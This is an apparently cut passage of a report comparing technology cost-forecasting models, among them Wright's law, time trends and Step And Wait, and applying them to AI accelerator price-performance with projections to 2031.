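Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Over long horizons, the errors of Moore's law grew faster than those of Wright's law, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's formula, which uses yearly rather than cumulative production, did significantly worse than the others at short horizons. This suggests that cumulative production carries some information that yearly production lacks, but the gap was small, which suggests that scale also matters a lot.

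The SKC model combines lagged Wright and Goddard, so it always fits past data at least as well as either of them, but its forecast errors grew significantly faster with the horizon than theirs did. Nagy and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, as they do for the Nordhaus model. Lafond and colleagues agree that estimating more than one parameter on records this short often makes forecasts worse. A model of accelerator prices with separate coefficients for time, production and research spending, all fitted to a few chip generations, would risk overfitting too.

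Forecast error depends more on the technology than on which of the five formulas is used. With α fixed at 0.175, raising β from the lowest formula's value to the highest increases the typical ten-year error from 49% to 61%. Raising B from its lowest value among the technologies to its highest increases that error from about 16% to a factor of 2.2. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Someone forecasting accelerators would learn more by measuring how erratic hardware prices are than by picking the best formula.

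### Five-year windows on 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues compared the two leading models more closely, using Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting method with five-year windows. They divided both models' errors by the recent volatility of each technology's cost. Without this step, a few volatile years in hard disk prices would count for more than decades of steady progress in milk production.

The experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the time trend, and its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two models' errors were also highly correlated, with the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so averaging the two forecasts would remove very little error.

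Lafond and colleagues' algebra shows why the race was so close. Suppose the experience curve is true and the forecaster knows future production. The forecast can still go wrong because of future shocks or because the estimated exponent is off. Knowing production doesn't help with the shocks. It can help with the exponent, because uneven production growth makes the exponent easier to estimate. If both models leave the same yearly noise, the experience curve's error variance from this source is the time trend's multiplied by

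r² / (r² + σ²)

where r is the yearly logarithmic growth of cumulative production, assumed to be the same in the future as in the past, and σ is the standard deviation of that growth. For transistors, r is 0.582 and σ is 0.122, so the factor is 0.96. All the extra information about production removes 4% of one part of the error. The factor is also 0.96 for hard disks. It is 0.85 for solar panels and 0.53 for wind turbines, whose production growth was much less regular.

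The table compares the models on the technologies in the same study that are closest to AI hardware. It gives the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost that each model leaves unexplained. These figures measure fit to the whole record, not forecasting accuracy.

| Technology | Time trend | Experience curve |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Solar panels | 0.153 | 0.145 |
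| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.314 | 0.364 |

Neither model wins consistently, and the largest gap, for hard disks, favours the time trend.

### Why Alberth got a different answer

Alberth's test differed from the later studies in ways that would favour the experience curve, though Lafond and colleagues don't trace the disagreement to a single cause. He measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production, while the later studies measured them in years. He also chose technologies that were still growing and fitted his curves to all the data since the start of each record.

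Time trends and experience curves can give different forecasts because cumulative production doubles quickly at the start of a technology's life and then more slowly. Suppose a company makes 100 units every year and its unit cost falls 20% with each doubling. Cumulative production doubles by year two, again by year four and again by year eight, so unit cost falls from $100 to $80, then $64, then $51. A time trend fitted to the first two years forecasts a 20% fall every year, which gives $21 in year eight, while the experience curve gives the correct $51. If cumulative production had doubled every year instead, the two forecasts would have been identical.

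The later designs would hide much of this advantage. Lafond and colleagues fit their time trend to only the last five yearly changes, so its forecasts slow down when the technology does. They also add an estimate of production from before each record starts, which removes some of the rapid early doublings in cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues instead fit to all the earlier data, and Moore's law did relatively worse at long horizons in their comparison, as this explanation predicts.

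Alberth's sample was also small, and he pooled errors from very different technologies without adjusting for volatility. Memory chips went through more than twenty doublings and nuclear plants through two, so a few fast-moving technologies dominate the long-range results.

The later tests are a better guide than Alberth's result to forecasting accelerator price-performance as long as production keeps growing steadily. Alberth's result suggests how inaccurate a time trend could be if production growth slowed sharply and costs depended on production.

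### Steps and waits

All these models forecast smooth progress, but buyers of computer hardware tend to see performance jump, stay flat for a while, and jump again. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a model of this pattern, called Step And Wait.

The model has one part for the size of the next step and another for the wait before it. Both parts combine the technology's own history with that of other technologies. If we leave out adjustments for other variables, the expected size of the next step is

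M(c + S) / (Mn + k)

where n is the number of steps so far, S is their total size in logarithms, and M, c and k are constants estimated from other technologies. For a new technology with no steps, the formula gives Mc/k, the typical first step elsewhere. As n grows, it approaches S/n, the average of the technology's own steps. The expected wait has the same form.

Magnetic storage and LED lighting show why it can be useful to separate the size of steps from the wait between them. Both have an average predicted step of about 40%, but the average wait is 1.25 years for magnetic storage and 3.6 years for LEDs, so storage improves about three times as fast in the long run.

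Sood and colleagues tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Their data cover 804 technology-years, some going back to the nineteenth century. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as pixels per square inch for monitors. They held back the most recent five years of each record, fitted the models to the earlier data, and started each forecast from the last observation in that data.

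Step And Wait had eight rivals. One was an exponential trend, three were S-curves (logistic, Bass and Gompertz), and two others, Gupta and Tobit II, also produced irregular jumps. The remaining two were a regression on yearly changes and a naive forecast that performance wouldn't change at all. Sood and colleagues ran most of them twice, the second time with extra variables such as the number of competing technologies and the average earlier wait. These are the median errors in the logarithm of performance:

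| Model | Without extra variables | With extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential trend | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | | 0.55 |

Step And Wait performed best in both comparisons. Without extra variables, forecasting no change surprisingly came second, and the exponential trend came last. A log error of 0.24 is about 27%, and one of 0.45 is about 57%.

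Step And Wait was the best or joint best of the eight models with extra variables on 10 of the 25 technologies, because many of them barely improved during the five test years. In five of those ten, it correctly forecast no step, and its error was zero to two decimal places. The model often did poorly where performance jumped. Its error for LEDs was 1.39, equivalent to a factor of four, and it tied for the worst of the eight on semiconductor memory, which had only entered the dataset in 2002. Step And Wait is a good model of when progress pauses, but this test gives less reason to trust its forecasts of how large the jumps will be.

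The staircase model still suits products sold in generations. The H100, released in 2022, remained about the fastest Nvidia chip in 16-bit arithmetic until the Blackwell generation arrived in 2024. A forecaster using the 54% yearly trend at the end of 2022 would have expected the best chip on sale to improve by that much within a year, but it didn't improve. Over two years, the trend gives a 2.4-fold improvement, which is close to what Blackwell delivered. A staircase can therefore improve a forecast for a particular purchase date, while a smooth trend works well enough over several generations.

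How much a step-function model helps also depends on the measure. The peak performance of the best chip stays flat between releases. A spending-weighted average rises more gradually as buyers switch to newer chips, and prices can change between releases. Sood and colleagues measured performance but not what buyers paid, so their comparison doesn't test forecasts of price-performance.

### Experts against models

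Forecasters can also ask experts instead of using a model. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. It compared 2019 costs with ranges that experts had given in various past years and with forecasts made, as if from past dates, using Wright's and Moore's laws.

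Overall, the models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it. Overconfidence may partly explain the experts' worse results, since their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'.

But both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, the team adds that the test covers one period and a group of correlated technologies. If one wave of policy made all six technologies cheaper at once, the test is closer to one observation than to six. The test is decent evidence that models beat experts,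 but it only weakly supports the claim that models are generally too pessimistic.

A broader forecasting tournament produced similar results for experts. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) forecast AI benchmarks, energy technology and other topics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that have since resolved. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

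Simple rules had an advantage on these questions because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The forecasters also erred in both directions. They were too pessimistic about AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. But they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. This makes it hard to correct expert forecasts of hardware by shifting them all in the same direction.

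Experts may do better if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then used data on other technologies to convert the answers into a range of learning rates. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This is promising, but Sievert and colleagues tested only three technologies, after the outcomes were known.

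### How far the results carry over to accelerators

Recent papers still rely on the older comparisons. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) calls Moore's and Wright's laws the two best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs, and chooses Moore's for its simplicity. It also cites a study of production in the Second World War in which the two laws predicted about equally well. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a paper on the cost of space launches, cites earlier literature for the claim that Wright's law forecasts best. No comparison from 2024 to 2026 seems to have replaced the 62-technology and 51-technology ones, so their weaknesses still matter.

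One weakness of both studies is their sample, which comes mainly from the same database of previously published experience curves. Forty of the 51 technologies in Lafond and colleagues' set are chemicals, plastics, fibres or metals. Low-density polyethylene and aluminium each appear twice. Only transistors and DRAM are computer chips, and nothing in the set resembles a complete processor with its own memory, software and dominant seller.

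The records are also short. Their median length is 15 years, and the first fit uses six of those, so the typical technology allows forecasts at most nine years ahead. Long records supply most of the forecasts. By the counting rule that gives 528 forecasts for transistors, the 78-year record for milk gives 2,628, about a third of the total for all 51 technologies. Cumulative milk production grew so steadily that the two models give practically the same forecasts for it. The models' overall accuracy is therefore similar partly because the sample includes technologies that cannot distinguish between them.

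Successful technologies are also over-represented. Researchers rarely publish experience curves for products that failed. Lafond and colleagues started from technologies whose costs had improved significantly and kept only those with growing production. Alberth acknowledges that all of his technologies had at least some success. These tests therefore measure how well a trend forecasts cost if progress continues, which isn't guaranteed for AI accelerators.

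The selection of technologies also helps to explain why exponential trends performed fairly well in the cost comparisons but badly against Step And Wait. Sood and colleagues included mature products such as incandescent bulbs, whose performance had almost stopped improving. Neither cost comparison included a no-change forecast, so we can't tell how much the best models improved on one. For accelerators, whose price-performance grows by 49% a year, a no-change forecast would soon be inaccurate.

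The contests also settled in advance what to count as one technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen, shows that this choice can change a forecast even when the learning rate stays the same. For example, the forecast depends on whether production of one design or in one region also lowers costs for the others. For accelerators, a forecaster has to decide whether Google's TPUs add to the same cumulative production as Nvidia's GPUs, and hindcasts on products like polyethylene can't help with that decision.

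The biggest weakness of all three tests is that they evaluated Wright's law using actual production, not forecasts of it. For transistors, the fitted exponent is 0.85, and cumulative production grew by 0.582 a year in logarithms. If a forecaster had expected 0.482 instead, the error in forecast log cost would have grown by 0.085 a year. After ten years, the cost forecast would have been too high by a factor of 2.3, even with a perfect exponent and no shocks. A time trend avoids this particular error because it doesn't use production. The narrow lead of Wright's law in these tests could easily disappear if forecasters had to predict production too.

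Alberth cites Schaeffer (2004), which compared past forecasts of solar panel prices with actual prices. Neither the engineers' estimates nor the experience curves were very accurate, partly because the forecasters wrongly assumed that recent production growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue.

Careful users of Wright's law now state their assumptions about future production. *From Sputnik to Starship* forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year, and it gives separate forecasts for faster and slower growth. An accelerator forecast based on Wright's law likewise needs a range for future chip production as well as for the learning rate.

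## Forecasting from time or from cumulative production

A time trend and Wright's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate. Suppose that rate has been 0.6 a year in logarithms and cost has fallen 33% a year, a drift of −0.4 in log cost. By Sahal's identity, the Wright's law exponent is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If a surge in output raises the growth of cumulative production to 0.9, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall 45% a year. If a slump cuts growth to 0.3, the predicted fall is 18% a year. The time trend predicts 33% in both cases. After five years, computation that costs $100 today would cost $14 under the time trend, compared with $5 after the surge and $37 after the slump under Wright's law.

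Accelerator output has changed pace enough for the choice between time and cumulative production to matter. Summed across chips, Epoch AI's sales data show quarterly spending rising from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold rise in constant dollars. Yearly spending was $39 billion in 2023, tripled to $120 billion in 2024, and grew 63% to $196 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If production drives progress, the surge should have sped it up, and slower growth should now slow it.

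### When production data improve a forecast

The transistor record showed that knowing future production helps a forecaster little when growth is steady. Lafond and colleagues' derivation also covers growth that changes. It starts from Wright's law in yearly changes:

change in log cost = −w × X + η

X is the year's growth in log cumulative production, and η is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates w from m past years and multiplies it by the production growth expected over the next τ years. New shocks add τσ² to the variance of the forecast error. The estimate of w is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ² divided by the sum of the squared past values of X, and the forecast multiplies this mistake by all the production growth to come. Together:

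error variance = σ² × [τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)]

If cumulative production always grows at the same rate r, the second term is (τr)²/(mr²), or τ²/m, and r cancels. The time trend's error variance has exactly the same form. Wright's law can therefore beat a time trend in this setting only if production growth has fluctuated. With fluctuations, the second term becomes

(τ²/m) × r_future² / (r_past² + s²)

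where s is the standard deviation of past growth.

For transistors, the last fraction falls from 0.96 to 0.24 if production growth halves, because any error in the exponent is multiplied by less growth. If Wright's law is true, the time trend forecasts poorly in that case because it still uses the old drift of −0.498, when the actual drift has shrunk to about −0.25.

Past fluctuations in production usually give Wright's law little advantage over a time-based model, because cumulative totals smooth most of them out. If yearly production grows at an average logarithmic rate g, Lafond and colleagues find that the standard deviation of growth in cumulative production is roughly that of growth in yearly production multiplied by √tanh(g/2). For a chemical whose output grows at a rate of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.22, so nearly four-fifths of the variation disappears. Accelerators keep more of the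 variation, with a multiplier of about 0.65 at 2.5-fold growth a year, because recent output makes up most of the total. Accelerator data could eventually distinguish the two models better than data on most of the 51 technologies in that study, but this would take more than three years of data.

### Which way causation runs

Even a precise exponent may not measure the effect of production on cost. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that using learning curves in this way raises major problems, one of which is that low prices also raise demand. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate the argument with two equations:

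cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

production = D₀ × cost^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Here b is the true effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost falls for unrelated reasons. Demand grows at rate d on its own and also responds to price with elasticity ε. If production grows exponentially, solving the equations and fitting an ordinary experience curve gives

fitted exponent = (a + bd) / (d + aε)

With a = 0.2, b = 0.2, d = 0.5 and ε = 1, the fitted exponent is 0.43, which implies a learning rate of 26%. The true exponent is 0.2, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by only 13%. A government that subsidised production based on the fitted curve would get half the saving it expected from each doubling.

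The bias in this example comes from a, the progress that would have happened anyway. If a is zero, the fitted exponent is exactly right, whatever the elasticity. If a is 0.2, a stronger demand response reduces the bias, since the fitted exponent would be 0.6 if buyers ignored price. But elastic demand undermines the obvious remedy of adding a time trend to the regression, because a chance fall in cost raises sales in the same period and the regression attributes the fall to the higher sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a simulation by Thompson (2012) in which cost depended only on time and persistent shocks, yet with elastic demand, regressions still found an effect of experience.

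Other evidence comes from technologies that improved before anyone sold them. Funk and Magee studied 13 science-based technologies in 2015, including organic transistors, quantum-dot displays and resistive memory. Funk summarises the results in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology). New materials produced most of the gains in displays and solar cells, and smaller features produced most of those in new kinds of integrated circuit. Commercial production can't have caused these early improvements, but it might still matter a great deal once it begins, so these cases only rule it out as the sole cause of progress.

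Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* that a time trend better describes long-term progress when the data come from various designs, and that experience curves may be more relevant to a single design made in one factory. Accelerator price-performance data clearly come from various designs, which favors a time trend. Lafond and colleagues report that Magee's team found steady exponential cost declines even where experience did not grow exponentially, but the team measured experience by yearly patents, a loose substitute for production.

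### Wartime production as a natural experiment

The effects of experience and time are easier to separate when production rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War came close to this condition because the US armed forces ordered what the fighting required, at a speed that stretched factories to their limits. Price was one of the government's twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three that the War Production Board listed in March 1942.

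Output also rose and then fell, which is rare in peacetime data. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less throughout. This counts against the idea that current scale sets cost, but both Wright's law and a time trend would predict it, so data on a single product can't show which of the two is right.

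Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some for ships and Ford vehicles. The second has early and late unit costs for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has contract price indices for branches of the War Department. They modelled changes in log cost using changes in log cumulative production and a constant monthly trend, which represents all progress unrelated to a product's own output.

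| Cost data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The learning rates follow from the study's estimated exponents. Leaving out time inflates all three rates, but the one for labour hours much less than the other two. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the version in the *Journal of Economic History*, concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

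The evidence is strongest for labour hours. In the contract data, the effect of experience is not statistically significant in the main regression with a time trend, and it disappears when each branch gets its own trend. The results also depend on estimates of how much each industry had produced before the war. The researchers found that time's share could exceed about 70% only if those estimates were implausible. Contracts often repaid manufacturers' actual costs, which gave them little reason to economise, so experience may have had less effect than it would in a competitive market.

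Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs. Boeing essentially froze the B-17's design after building 134 of the 6,981 it made, whereas accelerator buyers get a new design every year or two. The half-and-half split also depends on how fast production builds up, because experience's share is its exponent multiplied by the growth of cumulative output. For accelerators, an equal split is a reasonable middle case between the two pure models, but no one has estimated the split from accelerator data.

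### Choosing the experience variable

To use Wright's law on accelerators, a forecaster must decide what to count. Counting chips is simplest, but a Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon and an H100 only one, so counting each as one unit understates the growth in manufacturing work. Wafer area, the amount of silicon that factories process, corrects for this and is a suitable measure for studying how experience reduces manufacturing defects. It is a poor measure of experience in designing chips, which may depend more on how many generations a company has designed than on how many chips it sells.

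Chip production measured in units and in computing power can grow at different rates, even within months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Quarterly shipments therefore went through one doubling in computing power but only 0.72 of a doubling in units.

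Using total computation shipped as the experience variable puts performance on both sides of the equation, though the measure is convenient because Epoch AI publishes it. The cost of computation is spending divided by computation sold, and the experience variable is the running total of computation sold. Suppose price-performance improves with time alone, at a logarithmic rate of 0.4 a year, and production has no effect. If spending on chips stays constant, computation sold still grows at 0.4 a year, so the fitted exponent is 0.4/0.4 = 1 and the apparent learning rate is 50%. If spending grows at a rate of 1.0, the exponent is 0.4/1.4 = 0.29 and the apparent learning rate is 18%. The fitted learning rate therefore depends on how fast spending grew.

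Counting transistors has a milder version of the same fault, because designers get much of their extra performance from extra transistors. The 44% learning rate for transistors may partly reflect this effect, since it relates cost per transistor to the number of transistors made.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer faced a related problem because they measured cost as total cost divided by output. They replaced output and experience with values from earlier periods, and their results did not change. Using earlier values guards against errors in a single month's output figure, but it wouldn't help with accelerators, where performance trends upward on both sides of the equation.

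Wafer area is probably the best single measure of production for modeling manufacturing costs. Inflation-adjusted spending is a workable substitute because it leaves out performance and is available for every quarter in Epoch AI's data, but it counts a rise in the seller's margin as extra production.

### Shared and separate learning

The forecaster must also decide whose production to count. The contract manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the two use similar stacked memory, so lessons from making one should help with the other. But their architectures and software are largely separate.

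*The structure of technological learning* compares shared and separate learning curves for two types of electrolyser, the established alkaline type and the newer PEM (proton exchange membrane) type. PEM starts from about 24 gigawatts of past installations if the two types share a curve, and from about 1 gigawatt if each has its own. At a learning rate of 20%, halving the cost of the PEM electrolyser stack requires total spending of about $60 billion with a shared curve and $3 billion with separate curves.

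Added capacity cuts PEM's cost by more when PEM learns separately, because doubling a base of 1 gigawatt takes one more gigawatt, while doubling a base of 24 takes another 24. If the learning rate and today's cost are the same in both cases, adding 9 gigawatts cuts cost by about 52% from the small base and by 10% from the large one. With separate learning, however, PEM gains nothing from the alkaline units that others install.

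Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At a learning rate of 20%, adding them to a shared base of roughly 20 million accelerators, Epoch AI's count for late 2025, would cut costs by about 1%. Adding them to a hypothetical separate base of 4 million TPUs would cut costs by almost 6%.

A single learning curve for all accelerators is hard to defend because manufacturing experience probably spreads to most of TSMC's customers, while experience with chip design and software stays mainly within each company. The electrolyser study also recommends modelling learning separately by region when trade barriers keep knowledge from crossing borders. Export controls on chipmaking equipment make a separate curve sensible to consider for Huawei, since its production might do little to reduce the cost of Nvidia's chips, and vice versa.

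### Did the spending surge speed up progress?

The surge that began in 2023 offers a rough test. Like the wartime build-up, it can't have been mainly a response to falling prices, since quarterly spending rose sevenfold between early 2023 and the second quarter of 2024 while average price-performance grew only 6% a year. Epoch AI says the surge in capacity followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which means buyers wanted more chips mainly because AI models had become more useful.

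Price-performance has nevertheless improved at about its old pace. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the price-performance of the 2016 P100, which is growth of 49% a year over nine years. If the record is split at the start of 2023, growth was about 45% a year from the P100 to the H100 and 48% a year from then until the end of 2025. If the second period ends instead in mid-2025, when the GB300 first shipped, its rate is 60%, so the comparison can't show whether growth has accelerated modestly.

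Wright's law would have predicted a large acceleration in price-performance growth. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales starts in 2022, so earlier spending has to be assumed. If it had been growing 50% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.41, total spending before 2023 would have been about $37 billion. Adding the $355 billion that buyers spent over the next three years raises the total almost 11-fold, a logarithmic rate of 0.78 a year. An experience curve fitted to the earlier period has an exponent of 0.91. With cumulative spending growing almost twice as fast, it predicts that price-performance would grow 104% a year. Splitting the earlier progress equally between time and experience predicts 72%. A time trend predicts 45%, the closest to what happened.

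The result depends on how fast spending is assumed to have grown before 2023. If it had already been doubling every year, Wright's law would have predicted growth of about 66% a year, at the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for the spending-weighted trend. The surge is evidence against a simple experience curve with an immediate effect, but experience could still matter in several ways.

One is delay, since designing a new accelerator takes years and Nvidia must have settled much of the Blackwell design before most of the 2023 money arrived. Any benefit to design might appear only in later generations. Average price-performance rose 23% in 2024, when spending tripled, and 91% in 2025, when spending grew 63%. The timing so far is consistent with a delay, but it is equally consistent with the ordinary arrival of a new generation.

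Rising margins could also hide learning, because Wright's law describes production costs, not the prices Nvidia's customers pay. If strong demand let sellers raise the ratio of price to production cost by 30% between early 2023 and late 2025, price-performance growth of 49% a year would mean that performance per dollar of production cost grew about 64% a year.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that accelerator makers benefit from decades of experience in the rest of the chip industry. TSMC had made enormous numbers of phone and computer processors before 2023. If cumulative production includes those chips, the surge in accelerator production added little to the total, and Wright's law predicts that price-performance would improve only slightly faster. This version fits the data, but it also implies that a slump in accelerator production alone would slow improvement only slightly.

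### Projections to 2031

Projected spending on accelerators in 2031 depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Spending has grown an average of 2.7-fold a year since early 2023, but that can't continue, since it would bring spending to about $80 trillion in 2031. A more reasonable assumption is that spending keeps growing 63% a year, as it did in 2025. Even that is aggressive, since spending would reach $3.7 trillion in 2031. If the logarithmic growth rate halves, spending grows 28% a year and reaches about $850 billion.

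The table starts at the end of 2025 and assumes the same $37 billion of earlier spending. All three models match a drift of 0.4 a year over 2023 to 2025. Matching that drift with Wright's law requires an exponent of 0.51, or a learning rate of 30%. The exponent was 0.91 in the earlier period, and a change that large is a reason to doubt that the exponent is constant. In the middle model, half of the recent drift comes from time and half from experience.

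| | Spending grows 63% a year | Spending grows 28% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in cumulative spending | 24-fold | 8.7-fold |
| Price-performance gain, time trend | 11-fold | 11-fold |
| Price-performance gain, half time and half experience | 7.5-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Price-performance gain, Wright's law | 5.0-fold | 3.0-fold |

Under Wright's law, progress slows even if spending keeps growing 63% a year. The logarithmic growth rate of cumulative spending was 0.78 a year during the surge and would average 0.53 from now on, so price-performance growth would drop from 49% a year to 31%. Halving the growth rate of spending reduces the growth rate of cumulative spending by only about a third, because each year's purchases would still be large compared with all earlier purchases.

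The Wright's law forecasts are much less reliable than the time-trend forecasts because they depend on the unknown starting stock. If $400 billion of earlier chip production counts as relevant experience, cumulative production grew only 1.9-fold during the surge, and matching the recent drift requires an exponent of 1.9, a learning rate of 73%. With that exponent, price-performance would improve 21-fold by 2031 even in the slower spending scenario. A learning rate that high isn't credible, so if the larger stock is right, most of the recent progress must have come from something other than accelerator production.

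The time trend is the better starting point for forecasts if production grows roughly as expected, because it came closest during the surge and does not require guessing past or future output. The middle model is a useful check for a scenario in which accelerator spending slows sharply. It lowers the expected gain from 11-fold to about 6-fold, so a given amount of computation in 2031 would cost almost twice as much as with an 11-fold gain.

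## Testing the models on accelerator data

During the spending surge that began in 2023, the time trend came closer than Wright's law to the actual growth in accelerator price-performance. A hindcast would compare the two more carefully, but published hindcasts for accelerators are hard to find. The main studies fit a trend to all their chips at once. For example, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* covers 102 chips from 2007 to 2025 and finds that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year before adjusting for inflation. Such a fit describes the past well but doesn't show what the same method would have forecast in 2020.

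### Setting up the test

The forecaster should choose one measure at the start and keep to it, because changing it partway through can create the appearance of progress. The same study criticises "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress, for comparing 16-bit performance on old chips with 4-bit performance on new ones. It finds that this nearly doubles the estimated rate. The test here uses TPP per inflation-adjusted dollar, which still counts the GB300's extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic.

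The next step is to order the chips by when they shipped in volume, because announcement dates are too early and first-sale dates can be too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia shipped about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023, when H100 revenue first passed A100 revenue. Rounding to the nearest half-year puts the H100 at the end of 2022.

Each price should come from around the time the chip was new. Epoch AI estimates that the A100 cost $12,000 in 2022 and 2023, but The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported a street price of about $10,000 in mid-2020, worked out from the price of a complete server. It also reported that IBM charged $11,500 for the V100 in December 2017.

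The forecaster fits each model to the chips shipped so far, forecasts the price-performance of the next two chips, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value.

### Gains from chip to chip

Epoch AI gives price-performance directly for the H100, GB200 and GB300, and puts the GB300 at 37 times the P100. The figures for the V100 and A100 have to be calculated. An A100 performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 5.0 × 10¹⁵. Its $10,000 price is about $12,600 in late-2025 dollars, so a dollar bought 4.0 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second. An H100 at its 2025 price gives 6.1 × 10¹¹, so the A100 scores 0.65 relative to the H100. The V100 scores 0.22, based on a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*, a dataset by Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2019).

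| Chip | Shipping in volume | Price when new | Price-performance | Gain over previous chip | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | Mid-2016 | $5,700 | 0.063 | | |
| V100 | End of 2017 | $11,500 | 0.22 | 3.5-fold | 130% |
| A100 | Mid-2020 | $10,000 | 0.65 | 3.0-fold | 54% |
| H100 | End of 2022 | $30,000 | 0.80 | 1.2-fold | 9% |
| GB200 | End of 2024 | $37,000 | 1.72 | 2.2-fold | 47% |
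| GB300 | Mid-2025 | $43,000 | 2.30 | 1.3-fold | 79% |

The nine-year average is 49% a year, but the gain varied from one generation to the next. The V100 introduced tensor cores, which raised 16-bit throughput about sixfold while the price doubled. The H100 had 3.2 times the A100's TPP but cost three times as much, so TPP per dollar rose only slightly.

Several of these prices are rough. Epoch AI puts the H100's 2023 price between $27,000 and $35,000 and the GB300's between $38,000 and $49,000. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, an average of $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's revenue estimates imply an average closer to $30,000. The P100's score depends on the version of the card. Reuther and colleagues list a version with 2.12 × 10¹³ operations per second. At $5,700, it would score 0.072, which would reduce the nine-year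 gain from 37-fold to 32-fold.

### The forecast from 2020

A forecaster in mid-2020 with data on only the first three chips would have seen price-performance rise tenfold in four years, or 79% a year. Extrapolating that rate for five more years gives an 18-fold gain by mid-2025. The actual gain from the A100 to the GB300 was 3.5-fold, so the forecast would have been about five times too high. Using Epoch AI's later A100 price gives nearly the same result, with a tenfold gain before 2020 and a 3.7-fold gain afterward.

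The forecast error is larger for a developer who can't use 4-bit arithmetic. On 16-bit throughput alone, the GB300 scores about 1.5, slightly below the GB200, and the forecast is eight times too high.

Most of the error had already appeared by the end of 2022. The 2020 trend predicted a score of 2.8 for the H100, which scored 0.80. Most of that gap came from the H100's higher price. If Nvidia had sold it at the A100's inflation-adjusted price, it would have scored 2.1, and the forecast would have been only 36% too high.

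A longer record would have produced a much better forecast. Epoch AI found a 2.5-year doubling time in GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, which implies a fourfold gain over five years, close to the actual 3.5-fold. Starting the record with the P100 in 2016 gave the tensor-core jump far too much weight.

### Results for all the models

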